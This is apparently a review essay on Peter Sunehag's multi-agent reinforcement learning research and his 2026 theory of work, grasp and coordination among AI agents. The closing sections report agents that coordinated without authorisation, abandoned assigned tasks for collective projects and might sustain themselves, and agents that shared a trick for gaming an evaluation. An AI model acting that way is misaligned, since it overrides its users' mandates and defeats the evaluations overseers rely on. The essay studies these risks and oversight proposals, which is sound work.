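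Value decomposition fits teams of language models less well. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that the method's assumptions are hard to justify there, because one agent's message can help or harm depending on what the others have written. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys newer alternatives, including one that uses a language model to judge each agent's contribution.

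### Crowds and ecosystems

In Sunehag's next papers, agents no longer shared a reward. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), on which he is the seventh of nine authors, agents belong to species and live on islands. All members of a species share one neural network. If a species gets more reward on one island, more of its members go there in later episodes, although the total number of agents stays fixed.

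The purpose was to make agents explore. In a game called Clamity, each agent is a clam larva that swims until it settles permanently, grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food. Richer feeding spots lie more than ten steps away. An agent alone learns to settle immediately, because each step of swimming reduces its reward. Among many agents, clams whose shells touch earn nothing, so the agents learn to spread out and eventually find the richer spots.

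Leibo and colleagues then tested the agents alone. Those trained in changing populations went to the richer spots. Two kinds of agent trained alone, one of which got a bonus for curiosity, did not learn to do so. Agents trained in a fixed crowd of 32 also found the richer spots, though less reliably, so crowding seems to account for much of the effect. In a second game, where agents gained from specialising in different plants, four species earned more than a single species did.

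The ANU optimist explores because of how it chooses among hypotheses, whereas these agents follow their rewards, and competition changes where those rewards are. The paper's one direct link to Hutter's work is a footnote adapting the measure of universal intelligence that he and Shane Legg published in 2007, with habitats on Earth replacing its environments. Legg co-founded DeepMind, so the footnote may not have come from Sunehag.

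Sunehag was first author of *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems* (Sunehag, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which studied group behaviour in a simulated food chain of prey, mid-level predators and apex predators. The team ran it with tens of agents in a 3D physics simulation and with up to thousands on a 2D grid. The agents learned independently, could sense only their surroundings, and got no reward designed to encourage cooperation, yet they learned to coordinate both within and across species. This supports the idea that flocking and partnerships between species can arise from the pressures of hunting and being hunted, though a simulation cannot establish that they arose this way in nature.

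### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that learn together may work well only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which has Sunehag among its ten authors, introduced a test for this problem. Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, then test them in the same game with agents they have never met. The score is the average reward of the agents under test. The agents under test may be the majority, or a few visitors that have to fit in with the local conventions. The first version had 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios.

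The results for shared rewards were mixed. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward generally did worse than agents trained to maximise their own. Some had met only cooperators in training, and unfamiliar partners exploited them. Leibo and colleagues also cited the lazy-agent problem from 2017 as a reason. But in Clean Up, where somebody has to leave the harvest to clean a river, only the agents with shared rewards learned to do significantly better than chance.

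*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which Sunehag also co-authored, expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and let players have different roles. In one cooking scenario, an agent acting at random beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners. Both versions of the paper suggest using the suite in AI safety to measure how the tested agents affect everyone else's rewards. The main score leaves those rewards out, so a high score can hide harm to others.

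### Value decomposition inside one agent

Sunehag returned to value decomposition in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023), this time for a single agent. The agent contains several sub-policies, and one of them controls it for a whole episode. The program trains that sub-policy on the reward it earned. It also trains the others on the same episode, but as if every reward had been zero. For an episode with total reward $R$ under sub-policy $i$, the training error is

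$$(Q_i - R)^2 + \Big(\sum_{j \neq i} Q_j\Big)^2$$

The second part lowers the value that the other sub-policies assign to the places sub-policy $i$ visits, which encourages them to explore other places. The idea comes from ecology, where two species cannot live off the same limited resources indefinitely. Unlike in a team, it is always clear which sub-policy deserves the credit.

The 2023 paper states that this error is never smaller than the ordinary value-decomposition error, which squares the sum of the two parts. In fact, the ordinary error can be up to twice as large. For example, if each part is 1 before squaring, the new error is 2 and the ordinary one is 4. The slip does not affect the experiments.

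In a maze, an agent could eat one mushroom per episode. Green mushrooms gave a reward of 0.75 per step, blue ones 1.0 and red ones 1.25, but the red one was hard to find. All nine sub-policies settled on blue with ordinary training, while with the new method two chose green, two chose blue and five found red. In a harder task based on chemical reactions, a standard agent kept collecting a small, easy reward, while the new agent's best sub-policy learned to keep two reaction cycles going for a much larger reward. That sub-policy had five times as much training as each of the others, though the standard agent used all its episodes to train a single policy.

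Like the ANU optimist, the 2023 method explores in pursuit of reward, not novelty for its own sake, though by a different mechanism.

### Social norms and appropriateness

Sunehag's colleagues also studied social norms, shared standards of behaviour that groups usually uphold by approval or punishment. He did not co-author the two best-known experiments. Raphael Köster and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents learned to enforce and obey a useful rule better when their group also had a pointless one. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn what their group disapproves of from a public record of punishments, and are motivated to punish the same things. This design reduced free-riding.

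Researchers outside DeepMind have also used Melting Pot to study a different approach to norms. The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) assume that everyone follows some common set of rules, and they infer those rules from behaviour. They needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from punishments.

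Sunehag co-wrote *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), with Leibo as first author. It proposes that people often decide what to do by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this. AIXI, by contrast, chooses every action by calculating expected reward. Under this theory of appropriateness, conventions and sanctions determine which behaviour a group accepts, and they differ between settings and change over time. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should therefore behave differently.

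A serious objection is that prevailing standards may be out of date or unjust. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, which predates the theory, gives the example of machines that learn norms from children's stories. Even stories ten years old may contain ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned, and the machines could help preserve those ideas. Leibo, Sunehag and their co-authors could reply that standards change under their theory, so an appropriate system would have to keep up. But standards change partly because people break them, and a widely used system that follows the old ones could make change harder. Keeping up also doesn't help when the current standard is unjust. Vinitsky and colleagues noted that norms can discriminate unfairly against whole classes of people, and a system could do wrong by following such a norm.

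## The 2026 theory of work and coordination among agents

In most of his DeepMind papers, Sunehag and his co-authors compared agents by the reward they earned. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag compares systems by how much computation they need to reach a given result. He applies the same measure to groups, where part of the computation goes into coordination, and recommends who should direct AI agents.

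### Work and depth

AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but it does not account for the agent's own computation. Sunehag still measures descriptions by program length, but he also counts computation, which he calls work. A stated rule defines one unit of work, such as one executed instruction or one test of a candidate answer.

The count builds on logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. A result's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and its depth is the least work needed to produce it from a program close to that length. For example, a table showing whether each chess position with only a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost has low complexity, because the short rules of chess determine every entry, but high depth, because generating it takes a great deal of computation. A long random string has high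 complexity, because its shortest description is about as long as the string itself, but low depth, because a program that contains the string only has to print it.

Sunehag's main change is to measure program length on a fixed reference computer while counting the work of whatever system he is evaluating. That system may already contain stored knowledge. Let $w(\lambda)$ be the least work with which it can reach the required standard when its input, such as a hint, is at most λ symbols long. The depth of the result for that system is

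$$d(s) = w(C + s)$$

where $C$ is the length of the shortest program on the reference computer that gives an acceptable answer, and $s$ is a small allowance of extra symbols. Without a limit on the input, someone could hand the system the finished answer.

In one example, a test accepts exactly one string of $n$ bits, and the system searches for it by testing candidates in order. The right string is all ones, so it comes last. If the input reveals the first λ bits, the system needs $2^{n-\lambda}$ tests, so each extra bit of help halves the work. For $n = 20$, the system needs 1,048,576 tests with no help and 1,024 with ten bits. If it can run only 1,000 tests, it needs 11 bits of help. The answer has low complexity however long it is, because a short program can try every string until one passes, but the answer's depth for this system grows exponentially with $n$. A different search method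 might need fewer tests.

A system can also save work by keeping something it found earlier. Another of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it matches. A system that simulates every step needs 524,800 updates to work out one cell's value after 1,024 steps. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the value depends on only two of the starting cells. For 1,024 steps, these are the cell itself and the one 1,024 places to its right. A system that has stored this rule only needs to scan along the row and compare the two. Finding the rule is a separate task with its own depth.

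Sunehag cites only one of his own earlier papers, *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2014), from the ANU period. That paper cites both of the pair's 2012 papers on optimistic agents. Because program length depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, Sunehag and Hutter proposed that an agent should learn a reference computer on which good policies, and the environment itself, have short programs. Ockham's razor then becomes an instruction to the agent to find a language in which simple solutions are good ones. In 2026 Sunehag instead kept the reference computer fixed, so that he could compare the work different systems need for the same goal.

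### Grasp and grind

A system's grasp of a task is the performance it can reach at each work budget, with the limit on its input held fixed. One system has a better grasp than another if it can reach every performance level the other can with no more work, and at least one level with less. Some systems can't be ranked this way, as when one chess engine plays better with little computation and another with a lot. Sunehag uses the word "grind" for when a system with low grasp succeeds through a great deal of work.

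Language models choose their words partly at random, so Sunehag also asks how much work a model needs for a given chance of success. Suppose one model succeeds on 1 in 10 attempts and another on 2 in 5, all attempts cost the same, and a checker recognises a correct answer. The first model fails $k$ times in a row with probability $0.9^k$, so it needs 22 attempts to have at least a 90 per cent chance of success, while the second needs five. For a 99 per cent chance, the first needs 44 and the second needs 10. In Sunehag's example, both models can give the right answer with the same work if the input specifies which output to choose, but the second is more likely to choose it unaided.

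People may learn little from a problem solved by grinding through it. Sunehag discusses OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 88 hours. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that a solution found out of public view by an autonomous system with enormous computing power would add almost no value to mathematics. Sunehag judges the proof by whether it gives readers ideas that reduce their work on related problems, which cannot be determined from the amount of computation behind it. Other mathematicians used a language model to build on the proof the next day, and another pair later explained part of it more accessibly.

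Grind is also risky when a test only approximates the real goal. A program that stores the answers to the test questions passes the test but may fail on every other question. Sunehag shows that if passing the test takes less work than both passing it and meeting the goal, then every way of passing with the least work fails to meet the goal. If the goal is impossible, a persistent agent can succeed only on the test. Sunehag adds that an agent with low grasp may have the information for a sound moral judgement but not reach one within the work it spends on the question.

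Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires a chain of systems in which each helps produce the next, and each new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Improvement at other tasks alone does not meet the criterion.

AI development can speed up without meeting this criterion. If human effort is the bottleneck and AI agents take over some of it, the next system can arrive sooner even if each improvement takes more total computation. Progress can also speed up because more people and agents contribute. Sunehag cites GitHub's figure of 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

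### The work of coordinating

In Sunehag's smallest example of a group, two agents each receive one bit and must report whether the bits differ. If the agents have fixed roles, one sends its bit and the other works out the answer and reports it. Without roles, each agent sends its bit, works out the answer and reports it. A single process that receives both bits needs no messages.

| Operations | Single process | Two agents with roles | Two agents without roles |
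|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking for a role and acting on it | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sending, delivering and receiving | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Comparing the bits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reporting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finishing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 13 | 18 |

Two agents that cannot communicate fail on at least one of the four possible pairs of bits, however much work they do.

The agents can also set up the roles themselves. The first time their bits differ, the agent with 0 becomes the sender and the agent with 1 becomes the reporter. This adds three operations to that task and saves five on every later one.

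Finding the right roles takes much more work when agents have different abilities. Suppose ten workers must fill ten roles, and each role suits exactly one worker. Each trial shows whether one worker suits one role. The first role may take nine trials, since the tenth worker must fit if the other nine do not. The second may then take eight, and so on, for a total of 45. In general, $n$ workers can require $n(n-1)/2$ trials.

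Sunehag proves that no method that always follows the same rules can guarantee finding the roles of ten workers in fewer than 45 trials. In any complete assignment, two workers could swap roles unless a trial has ruled out at least one of the two new pairings. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and in the worst case each pair needs its own trial. Once the group knows the assignment, it can meet any request with a single action. But if four workers leave and four new ones fill their roles in an unknown order, the group may need another six trials. The count includes only trials and workers' actions, not planning or remembering.

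Replacing one part of an organisation can also take a lot of work. In Sunehag's example, adopting either of two designs takes a small, fixed amount of work at the start. Later, other tools come to depend on $T$ separate responses from the chosen design. If those responses have no shorter description and the old records will no longer be available, switching designs without breaking the tools takes work proportional to $T$. The same reasoning could apply to arrangements among AI agents that people rely on.

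A single process doesn't always need less work than a group. Sunehag gives a condition under which it never needs more: for every successful run by the group, a single process must be able to reach the same result with no more work and no more input. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, but it shows what to check in a real system. The count of work leaves out elapsed time, where the data is, privacy and permissions. For example, two hospitals might be unable to pool patient records even if pooling would save computation.

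As evidence from real systems, Sunehag cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published results. On the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents share the work evenly, each of the four produces about half as many tokens as a single agent working alone, and each of the sixteen about a quarter. A group could therefore finish sooner even though it uses more computation.

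### Who should direct the agents

Sunehag's safety argument starts from the work that goes into coordination. Agents that work together make commitments to one another, and shared notes and role assignments can carry those commitments into later tasks. The group may then pursue goals that no user assigned, including keeping itself going. In August 2026, OpenAI and investigators at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated without authorisation and left their assigned tasks for collective projects.

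Sunehag recommends training agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with their users. Within an approved mandate, an agent could do extensive work and direct other agents without asking permission at every step, but it would refer anything beyond the mandate to its user. He applies the same rule to robots and household devices, because a series of requests between devices could gradually redirect them towards purposes nobody had approved. He says devices should also not take new directions from people they have not been assigned to follow, or from intentions they infer from someone's gaze.

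He also warns against letting a society of agents take over social coordination. Such a society could devote more and more of its work to sustaining itself and pursuing its own priorities. He notes that resources help with many different goals, so an agent's skill at acquiring them is no evidence that it serves its user.

None of Sunehag's theorems shows that coordination creates new goals. The two agents in the table follow a fixed program, and the trials with workers only give yes-or-no answers, so neither model contains anything that could develop a goal. That part of the argument rests mainly on the incident that OpenAI and the investigators reported in August. The incident is strong evidence that agents can abandon their tasks for a joint project, but one case cannot establish how often this happens or that a society of agents would increasingly serve itself. Sunehag also cites a 2026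 case study, by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, of AI agents doing mathematical research as a group. Some of those agents shared a trick for gaming the evaluation, and others noticed and tried to stop it.

The theorems don't show that human direction saves work either. A human-directed team still consists of separate agents that exchange messages, so the single process in the table doesn't model it. Fixed roles save five operations no matter who assigns them, and a human manager who didn't know the ten workers' abilities could also need 45 trials. Sunehag expects a directed team to save the work of finding partners and negotiating roles, but accepts that supervision and checking also take work. He calls for a comparison between independent agents and a directed team with the same computing budget, tools and permissions, but doesn't report one.

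The recommendation to leave authority with users could still be right even if it is less efficient. A harder problem is how broad an agent's mandate should be. An agent allowed only to book meetings its user has already approved is easy to control but saves little time. An agent told to "run the project" might settle most of the agreements and priorities itself, which is what Sunehag wants to avoid.

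### Governing agents through markets

A brief search found no published replies to Sunehag's paper. Another group at Google DeepMind had already proposed a different approach, which he does not cite. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in groups of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and if it is right, making each agent safe is not enough.

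Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another in "sandbox economies", which are fully or partly closed off from the outside. Market rules, backed by audits, reputations and oversight, would govern their transactions. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) discusses distributional AGI in relation to law and financial governance, and cites a governance framework for it by Pierucci and colleagues.

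Both proposals keep some form of oversight, but Sunehag relies mainly on each agent to recognise the limits of its mandate and refer decisions back, while Tomašev and colleagues rely more on the rules under which agents interact. Their approach has an advantage when harm comes from many agents that each act within their instructions. If thousands of users tell their agents to sell a share whenever its price falls by 5 per cent, the agents could cause a crash even though each respects its mandate. A market rule that pauses trading could help.

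Sunehag draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because working within one can avoid the cost of repeatedly making contracts in a market. A directed team could have the same advantage when similar tasks recur, while a market may suit agents whose users have no common manager. Reputation in a market could also give agents a reason to put their standing ahead of their users' tasks, which is close to the self-maintenance that worries Sunehag. A market could combine the proposals by rejecting any agreement outside an agent's mandate, though someone would still have to define the mandate clearly enough for the market to check.
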